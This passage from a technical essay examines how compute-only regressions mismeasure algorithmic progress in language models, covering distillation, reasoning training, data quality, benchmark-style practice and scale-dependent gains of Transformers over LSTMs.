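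Ho and colleagues got a slope above the within-family average from the pooled data and one below it after adding release date. Biases in both directions would explain this. Random errors would account for the lower slope if their variance were about a third of the variance in compute that release date doesn't explain. Selection would also account for it if models with ten times the compute of their contemporaries had recipes about half as efficient. However, slopes vary enough between families that the shortfall may not be real.

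### Compute that nobody counts

Compute figures usually count only a model's own training, so some of their errors are always underestimates. A regression attributes the effect of the uncounted compute to better software.

The clearest case is distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, training it took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But a developer starting from nothing would have to train both models, which takes at least 103% of BERT's training compute, plus the compute the teacher uses to produce the outputs that the student copies. Counting only the student's compute leaves out the teacher's and makes distillation look like a software gain of more than thirtyfold.

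If developers mostly distil small models, the missing compute is largest for the models with the least recorded compute. Small models then score too well for their recorded compute, which makes the slope too flat. Developers also distil larger models. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

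Developers also use models to write training text. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, but its estimates of training compute exclude text generation. Adding 25% raises log compute by only 0.1, so this omission can't explain much. The larger omission is probably the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text. Leaving this out may help explain why Microsoft appears 60 times as efficient as small developers in the regression of Mertens and colleagues, who count only parameters and tokens.

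It isn't obvious how much of a teacher's compute an analyst should add to a student's. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, mainly so that developers can't use distillation to stay below regulatory thresholds. This count is right for a developer that would have to build the teacher first, but for one that already has the teacher, the only additional compute is the student's own training. A regression that added the teacher's full compute to every student would count the same training run many times and make small models look very inefficient.

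Most of the main studies avoid the distillation problem by leaving models out. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models, and Whitfill and colleagues chose families with little distillation. But Ho and colleagues note that many recent models probably learned from some synthetic text, and that there is no obvious threshold for excluding them. Their frontier estimate hardly changed when they put the distilled models back, so distillation doesn't seem to distort that estimate much, but it could matter more in datasets with many small models.

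### Reasoning models and compute at the time of use

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from a score for each attempt, uses additional compute, and outsiders rarely know how much. Developers may also need to train separate reward models to judge the attempts. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably used less than 10% as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, its likely base. The model's score nevertheless rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on competition problems from MATH Level 5.

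Reasoning training used little compute for o1, but the amount then grew about tenfold every three to five months. A tenfold increase would raise it from a tenth of pre-training compute to an equal amount. An analyst who counts only pre-training would then miss half the training compute of the newest models and attribute the resulting gains to software.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expressed the early gains as equivalent increases in training compute. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

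This S-curve is itself a compute-only regression. OpenAI improved its software from one GPT model to the next, so the curve is probably too steep and the estimate of 10 too low, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If software improved with compute at the rate found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (λ = 0.71), the corrected estimate would be 10^1.71, or about 50.

Only part of this gain comes from training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and turning it on makes the answers 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI compared the two settings and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain would consist of about a threefold gain from each.

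Whether a regression on training compute understates the role of compute by omitting inference compute depends on the question. A study of training compute is right to leave inference compute out of the slope. But the usual calculation then attributes the gain from extra thinking to software, although the user gets it by paying for more computation. Mertens and colleagues avoided this by leaving reasoning models out of their main analysis, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* avoided it by covering only pre-training, so their results don't describe how the frontier has advanced since late 2024.

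### Designs that would avoid the problem

Whitfill's first remedy is to assign compute or algorithms at random. A laboratory could take an old recipe and a new one, train each with several compute budgets, and record all the compute it used. Recipe quality would then be unrelated to compute by design. The experiment would also show whether the new recipe raises the line's slope or only its height.

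Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that we would now learn more from such experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They acknowledge that the main obstacle is compute, because testing a method at frontier scale takes as much of it as a frontier training run. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for example, used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP.

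Existing model families are a cheaper but imperfect substitute. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models' extra compute went entirely into parameters, and the slope may understate the gains from compute divided well between parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using Hoffmann's formula to calculate the least compute that would have reached each model's loss. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation in log time horizon within families, up from 91%.

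Whitfill's other remedy is an *instrument*, an outside cause that changes how much compute developers use but has no other link to capability. For an instrument z, the covariance with capability is k times the covariance with compute, so

k = Cov(z, y)/Cov(z, c)

Suppose some developers receive their chips late, after settling on their training recipes, and have to shorten their training runs. If they use 0.5 orders of magnitude less compute than similar developers and score 0.4 log-odds lower, then k = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 log-odds per order of magnitude. Random errors in the compute figures don't bias this estimate, because those errors are unrelated to the delay.

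Whitfill doesn't name an instrument, and good ones are hard to find. Export controls on AI chips, for instance, reduce the compute available to Chinese developers but also give them a strong reason to improve their algorithms. A comparison based on the controls would therefore make compute look less important than it is.

Random measurement error is easier to correct. For some models, an analyst can estimate compute once from parameters and tokens and again from the number of chips and the training time. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, one estimate can serve as an instrument for the other. This removes the shrinkage but not any selection bias.

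## How much of the omitted progress is better data?

Better data may account for between an eighth and nine-tenths of the software progress in language models since 2019. The high estimates come from small models scored on question-and-answer benchmarks, and the low ones mostly from studies of how well models predict text. The bias in a compute-only slope depends only on total software progress, but data's share affects how long that progress can continue, because a better way of selecting text may stop helping at scales where a better architecture still does.

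### Why a token count misses quality

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Compute figures include all of that growth but none of the improvement in text quality, because training on high-quality text takes as many operations per token as training on low-quality text.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality factor Q to Hoffmann's formula for the loss:

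L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as more of the text is corrupted. The exponent γ sets how strongly the loss depends on quality. Under the formula, D tokens of corrupted text teach a model as much as a smaller number of clean tokens, D × Q^(γ/β).

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted up to half of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. In a second experiment, on English-to-German translation, they blanked out tokens instead and got β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173.

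They concluded from these low values of γ that models tolerate moderate corruption better than statistical theory predicts, since the theory implies an exponent of 1 or more. But the theory's exponent describes the effective amount of data, so it should be compared with γ/β. For language modelling γ/β is 1.01, which matches the simplest version of the theory. A dataset with half its documents corrupted was worth about as much as a clean one half its size, so the model learned almost nothing from the corrupted half. For translation γ/β is 0.69, and a half-corrupted dataset was worth about as much as a clean one 62% of its size.

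These results imply that if half the documents are corrupt, a developer needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, and therefore twice the compute for a model of the same size. Cleaning the text would then give a twofold compute-equivalent gain, which adds 0.3 to q, the data term in the omitted-variable formula. Under the fitted law, the gain is the same at every scale. Subramanyam and colleagues found a similar γ for all three dataset sizes, but they used only one size of model for each task, so they couldn't test whether larger models cope better with bad text. They also knew Q because they had added the noise themselves, whereas researchers working with real web text have to infer quality from how well the resulting models perform.

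### The argument that most of it is data

One AI researcher argues from experience in the field that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is better data. In the researcher's view, few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pre-training and post-training, and both rely heavily on suitable data.

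The researcher's main example is Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The researcher compares Llama 2 to an untutored child and Qwen3 to one whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 may still be more accurate on obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that.

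This comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, and a token count captures the difference in size. The researcher also cites the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data. Each has revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. A sceptic replies that developers seem to spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments. Neither spending figure shows how much better data contributes to progress, because a cheap filter can improve a model more than an expensive dataset does.

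*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attempts a rough split between better data and other sources of progress, using Andrej Karpathy's open-source training program nanochat. Training a model with nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold difference. The essay's guesses are a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of training operations, by a factor of 40 in total, and data accounts for 56% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. The essay offers the factor of 8 only as a plausibility check.

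### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

The researcher who argued for the importance of better data also proposed testing this by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Two other researchers published a small version of this experiment in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings, without the data) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its creators kept the pages that a classifier they had trained predicted would improve a model's performance.

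The researchers trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, varying model size at each to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at one budget, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured compute-equivalent gains relative to the 2019 versions.

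At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year. Both improvements together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year.

The joint figure is surprisingly low. A gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, or 1.88-fold a year. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply in compute savings. Better text reduces the compute needed to match the 2019 score, and the newer recipe may help less at such small budgets.

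The gains overlap, so the share credited to data depends on the order of the changes, as it did for compute and software in the earlier regressions.

| Order of changes | Gain from data | Gain from model recipe | Data's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Model recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of the two | 7.0× | 2.1× | 72% |

Data contributes more than algorithms in either order, though barely in the second. The total is modest compared with other estimates of software progress. If software improved 1.57-fold a year at the frontier while compute grew 4.5-fold, a compute-only slope would be 1.3 times the true slope. At the more usual estimate of threefold software progress a year, it would be 1.7 times the true slope.

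The total might be too low for larger models, for several reasons the researchers give. Some changes to model recipes help only at larger scales or with longer texts, and the researchers didn't test improvements in tokenisers. They also think that much of the value of model research lies in making large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't capture this benefit.

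Data's estimated share may also depend on model size. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they may benefit more from careful selection than large ones do. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of programming or problem-solving might have ranked the collections differently.

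### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows with data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model as fast as possible. Entrants in its main track use eight H100 chips to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to 124 million active parameters, until it reaches a fixed loss on the web dataset FineWeb. The data stay the same, so any speedup comes from the model and the training method.

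According to a 2026 analysis of the competition's records, the gain since GPT-2 has been about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold over seven years. Since the competition began in 2024, nearly all the time saved has come from using fewer operations, and faster software accounts for only a factor of 1.1.

The analyst, who had also worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, notes that the paper's experiments imply almost the same yearly rate, 1.58, for models of about this size. The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only 2.9-fold. Competitors have also tuned their entries to one model size and one target, and the competition's founder expects some of the tricks not to work on larger models.

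The analyst used Karpathy's replications of GPT-2 to estimate the contribution of data. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, Karpathy matched the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 on the benchmark HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. Matching the largest GPT-2 took fewer than 30 billion tokens, a reduction of only three- to fourfold.

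The analyst argues that much of this reduction in compute comes from using data better. OpenAI probably went through a small collection about ten times, while the replications used each page once and balanced parameters and tokens better. With a larger collection of similar quality, OpenAI might have needed much less compute. That leaves perhaps a two- to fourfold gain from data quality itself. All of these figures rest on little information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and the estimated number of passes could be off by a factor of 3.

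### Why the estimates differ

With the tenfold saving in data, the total gain over GPT-2 is about 300-fold. The table shows data's share of that gain on a logarithmic scale, next to the shares from the other two comparisons.

| Comparison | Gain from data | Data's share of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 4× to 12× | 52–92% |
| GPT-2 and nanochat | 8× | 56% |
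| GPT-2 and the speedrun, quality only | 2× to 4× | 12–24% |
| GPT-2 and the speedrun, with better use of data | 10× | 40% |

Repeated passes over the old text can't explain the 12-fold gain in the crossed experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains, so the old text didn't need to be repeated. The researchers also gave the old recipe a well-chosen model size, which removes some of the historical gain from better training practice. This may be one reason their gain for model recipes is so much smaller than the speedrun's.

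A more likely explanation is that the two measure capability differently. Speedrun competitors try to lower the loss on ordinary web text, and selecting pages for their educational content does little to lower it. The crossed experiment used quiz-like benchmarks, and the pages in UltraFineWeb were chosen for their predicted effect on performance.

Other evidence fits this explanation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares its own experiments, all on one dataset, with the 22,000-fold software gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from losses. Its latest version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain without any improvement in data, which leaves a factor of 6.5. Even if better data supplied all of that factor, it would account for only 19% of the total gain on a log scale. The paper also cites a comparison of web datasets on benchmarks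 at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The efficiency of most older datasets differed by less than a factor of 3, while the developers of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, claimed a tenfold gain.

The size of the data term q depends on how the analyst measures capability. Most of the omitted software progress is probably algorithmic in a regression on losses, but better data could easily be the larger part in a regression on benchmark scores, at least for small models.

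### Does better data still help at larger scale?

If better text only made each token count for more, as in the formula with Q, just one constant in the scaling law would change and the compute-equivalent gain would be the same at every scale. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger set of models in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the pages. They then trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version.

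All the constants changed, including the exponents. Versions whose loss fell faster with scale also tended to start from a higher loss, so the curves often crossed, and the best dataset for small models was frequently not the best for large ones. Ardalani and colleagues therefore advise against choosing data based on small experiments. For the same reason, a gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP is not a safe basis for explaining progress at 10²⁶ FLOP.

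Some gains from better data are very large. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text but reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well brought the total reduction to a factor of 300.

These figures are uncertain because Ardalani and colleagues read them off projected curves. Their largest possible run, 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, would use about 10²² FLOP, but they extend the curves past Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 4,000 times as much. The projections are also sensitive to the irreducible loss E, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.50 across the five filtered versions they compare most closely, compared with Hoffmann's value of 1.69. Values this low would mean that language is almost perfectly predictable, and removing duplicates can't make it so. The fits therefore probably don't separate E from the other terms well.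 The fact that the curves cross is better evidence than any particular estimate of the compute saved.

### When filtering stops helping

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether a developer with enough compute should filter web text at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, the one used for DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each version for many passes, then measured the loss on three other datasets, two of which contain educational or textbook-like writing.

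At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on it than on most of the five filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model soon learns what it can from so little text. The 98% that the filter removed was worse on average, but a model could still learn from it.

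Large models even benefited when Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within extra web pages and added those pages to the sample. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without the extra pages, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. When the added text was strings of random letters, which contain no such information, the larger models came close to their normal loss. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately, so that it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text.

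The larger the text collection, the more compute it takes before filtering stops helping. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text began to give better results than a moderately filtered version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pre-training runs, and would take nearly five years to reach if compute grew fivefold a year. The full archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, so this estimate could be very inaccurate.

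Filtering therefore still helps today's developers, but the gain should start shrinking well before it disappears. The strictest filters may already be too strict for the largest models. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion at Hoffmann's ratio. Training that model would take more than five passes through the dataset, and earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four.

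Deduplication may keep its value for longer than filtering. It removes text that the model has already seen, whereas a quality filter also removes information that appears nowhere else. Mohri and colleagues ran their experiments on small random samples, which contain few duplicates, so the results can't show whether this is right. They also didn't cover newly written text, such as worked solutions by experts, which adds information instead of selecting from what exists.

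So in a compute-only regression, λ, the amount of software progress that comes with each order of magnitude of compute, may vary with scale. If selecting better pages helps small models most, it contributes less to the bias along the frontier than the 12-fold gain suggests. Architectural changes whose gains grow with scale contribute more than their gains in small models suggest.

### Practice for the test

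Training text can also raise benchmark scores by resembling the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from cheating, in which the training text contains the actual test questions. In the comparison of base models described earlier, the newer models' lead at equal compute almost vanished after every model received the same task-specific training.

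The older models accounted for most of the change. Many had scored no better than chance and then gained ten points or more, while the newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already received similar training. Differences between developers also shrank. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, scores in all three families followed much the same trend with compute. The researchers found a similar pattern in 36 other models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

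The researchers drew a curve through the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models. The area between the curves measured how far the newer models had moved the frontier. Giving every model the same practice reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so more than four-fifths of the apparent progress at a given level of compute disappeared on both benchmarks.

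A small amount of practice can substitute for a lot of compute. Without practice, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 23 times less. That gain is nearly twice the gain from six years of better text in the crossed experiment, and the fine-tuning takes almost no compute compared with pre-training. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the first is measured at the point where models start to beat chance and the second is an average over ten benchmarks.

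Compute also predicted MMLU accuracy better after practice. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation before the extra training and 95% afterwards. Differences in practice had obscured a simple relationship with scale, which supports the view that compute explains most of the differences between models. It doesn't show that data quality is unimportant, since practice examples are themselves data.

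### Is a higher score from practice a gain in capability?

On MMLU, most of the newer models' advantage seems to come from skill at the multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead took each model's answer to be the most likely continuation of the question, as is usual for ARC and HellaSwag, the gap between newer and older models fell from 7 points to less than 1. They conclude that the newer models don't necessarily know more. An analyst who wants to measure knowledge should exclude this gain or use the continuation format.

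GSM8K is a harder case. Its problems take several steps, and a model that learns from practice to solve unfamiliar ones has gained a useful ability. The older models could have gained the same ability with little extra training, so the newer models' lead was not evidence of a better architecture or pre-training method. But the older models, as released, would have given users worse answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers of later Games let everyone do it. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. This works well for separating the effects of compute and data, because it removes one of the largest differences in the data. But the comparison would be a poor guide to how useful each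 model was on release, when their preparation still differed.

It also matters how far practice transfers to other tasks. Preparation for MMLU also closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag once those benchmarks used the same multiple-choice format, so it carries over to new questions of the same type. If a developer covers enough types of task, the resulting improvement may be hard to distinguish from general ability. But if the gains are limited to the tasks covered, benchmark scores will overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

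The same doubt applies to the crossed experiment, because its benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. Its newer collections may contain more information about the world, or they may contain more text that resembles quiz questions. Giving all 49 models the same practice before testing them would show how much of the 12-fold gain remains.

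## Is algorithmic progress partly caused by growth in compute?

The slope in a regression on compute alone includes some of the effect of better software. Including it is an error only if the software would have improved just as much without the growth in compute. That is doubtful, because larger training runs can make an existing algorithm more valuable, and larger compute budgets let researchers run more of the experiments that lead to new ones.

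The main evidence about larger training runs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold software gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, suggests that much of the apparent algorithmic progress may be due to scaling compute, with many small innovations adding little.

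### The LSTM, the Transformer and the change of balance

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory that holds everything it retains from earlier text. In a Transformer, each token instead draws directly on all the earlier ones, and the model can process every token of a training text at the same time.

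*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. The paper argues that this overhead makes the Transformer a poor choice for very small models, and that its advantage appears as models and datasets grow.

Switching from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's does not change the architecture. Kaplan's advice favoured parameters, so models that followed it became more unbalanced as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that correcting the balance reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

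### Most innovations add little

Gundlach and colleagues first measured other innovations by removing them one at a time from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. SwiGLU, a newer activation function (the rule for how strongly each unit responds to its input), reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding token order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by a factor of less than 1.05. Moving the step that rescales the signals inside each layer reduced it the most, by a factor of 1.87.

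These gains don't multiply. Four of the changes separate the modern Transformer from one like the 2017 original. The product of their individual gains is a 3.55-fold saving, but when the researchers reversed all four together, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part from a design built around it exaggerates that part's contribution.

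The modern Transformer was 7.9 times more compute-efficient than an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Other studies estimate further gains of 2 times from mixture-of-experts models, 3 times from better datasets and 1.6 times from better tokenisers. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76 times, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gain that grows with scale

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each:

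L − 1.9 = A · C^−α

Here 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. A higher exponent means loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, which suggests that the innovations separating them help about equally at every scale.

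Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for frontier compute in 2023, gives the following gains.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Of the total gain, 22% did not need growth in compute, because the 2017-style Transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP (7.9/1.33). The other 66% appeared only because developers trained Transformers with far more compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in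 hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Sanderson and colleagues made a rough check at intermediate scale, using results in the original Transformer paper to compare the Transformer with the best earlier translation systems. One Transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for a rival system, a gain of about 20-fold. A larger one needed 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10²¹ for an ensemble of convolutional networks, a gain of about 50-fold. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer imply gains of about 85-fold and 160-fold at the same budgets. The extrapolation may therefore be too steep, but the comparison can't settle this because translation is a different task and the ensemble was not an LSTM.

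### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference

The rate of algorithmic progress is ambiguous when an algorithm's gain depends on scale. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute than the last, and changes nothing else. It is unclear how fast the developer's algorithms are improving, because the algorithm stays the same while its gain changes with compute.

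Gundlach and colleagues show that the answer depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. The compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2-fold relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token.

The 63% follows from the exponents. When a modern Transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match it. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. If compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, the advantage grows by 63% a year and is 11.5 times as large after five years, even if the developer invents nothing new.

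Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much further a developer still using LSTMs would have fallen behind. A developer who already uses dense Transformers would gain only the factor of 2 from switching, however long the series continues. The same problem affects any estimate that compares recent models with a much older recipe.

The 0% figure also depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies that each found that the gain rises with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If they are right, the developer's series would also show progress against a dense Transformer, again without any new invention.

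### A regression with an interaction

The earlier equation for capability, y = k(c + a + q), assumes that better software adds the same amount at every scale. To drop this assumption, let A be 0 for an LSTM and 1 for a Transformer, and let c be the number of orders of magnitude by which compute exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP. Leaving out data and random error,

y = k(c + a₀A + δAc)

Here a₀ is the Transformer's advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and δ is how much that advantage grows with each tenfold increase in compute. The slope is k for an LSTM and k(1 + δ) for a Transformer. For the 2017-style Transformer, a₀ is about 0.8 (a 6-fold gain) and δ is about 0.33, since 0.089/0.067 = 1.33.

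Suppose the field moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, so c rises by 7. Capability then rises by 7 + 0.8 + 0.33 × 7 = 10.1, in units of k. The last term, 2.3, would be zero if only compute or only the algorithm had changed.

| Order of changes | Credited to compute | Credited to the algorithm | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 7.0 | 3.1 | 69% |
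| Algorithm first | 9.3 | 0.8 | 92% |
| Average of the two | 8.15 | 1.95 | 81% |

Putting capability on a logarithmic scale no longer makes the order irrelevant once the interaction is included. More or better data would give a more precise estimate of δ but could not determine how to divide the 2.3 between the factors. The averages are Shapley values, which by convention split the joint gain equally.

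The coefficients don't measure how much the algorithm and compute each contributed, either. The coefficient on A is 0.8 only because c is counted from 10¹⁵ FLOP. Counting c from 10²² FLOP would raise the coefficient to 3.1, making the algorithm look almost four times as important, without changing the regression's predictions.

A compute-only regression is still partly right. In this example, a line from the first model to the last has a slope of 10.1/7 = 1.44k. This is 44% too steep for scaling up an LSTM, but only 8% too steep for scaling up a Transformer, which has a true slope of 1.33k. So three-quarters of the apparent bias is a real effect of compute on the models that developers now train.

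The extreme alternative in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which better algorithms help only once there is enough compute to use them, has the form

capability = min(A, T) · T

In this equation, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is greater than T, capability equals T², so doubling compute quadruples capability.

Capability data alone often can't distinguish a steeper slope from faster growth in compute. In Fogelson and colleagues' model, improving the scaling exponent has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate of investment by a constant. Ho and colleagues consider whether progress raises k, the slope, instead of b, the height of the line. Testing this would require comparing gains at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which they leave for future work.

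### How much of the measured progress this explains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes uses these results to argue that the well-known 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact. He argues that if Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, researchers using the usual method would measure an additional tenfold gain even if nobody had improved an algorithm in those seven years. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, better data or post-training.

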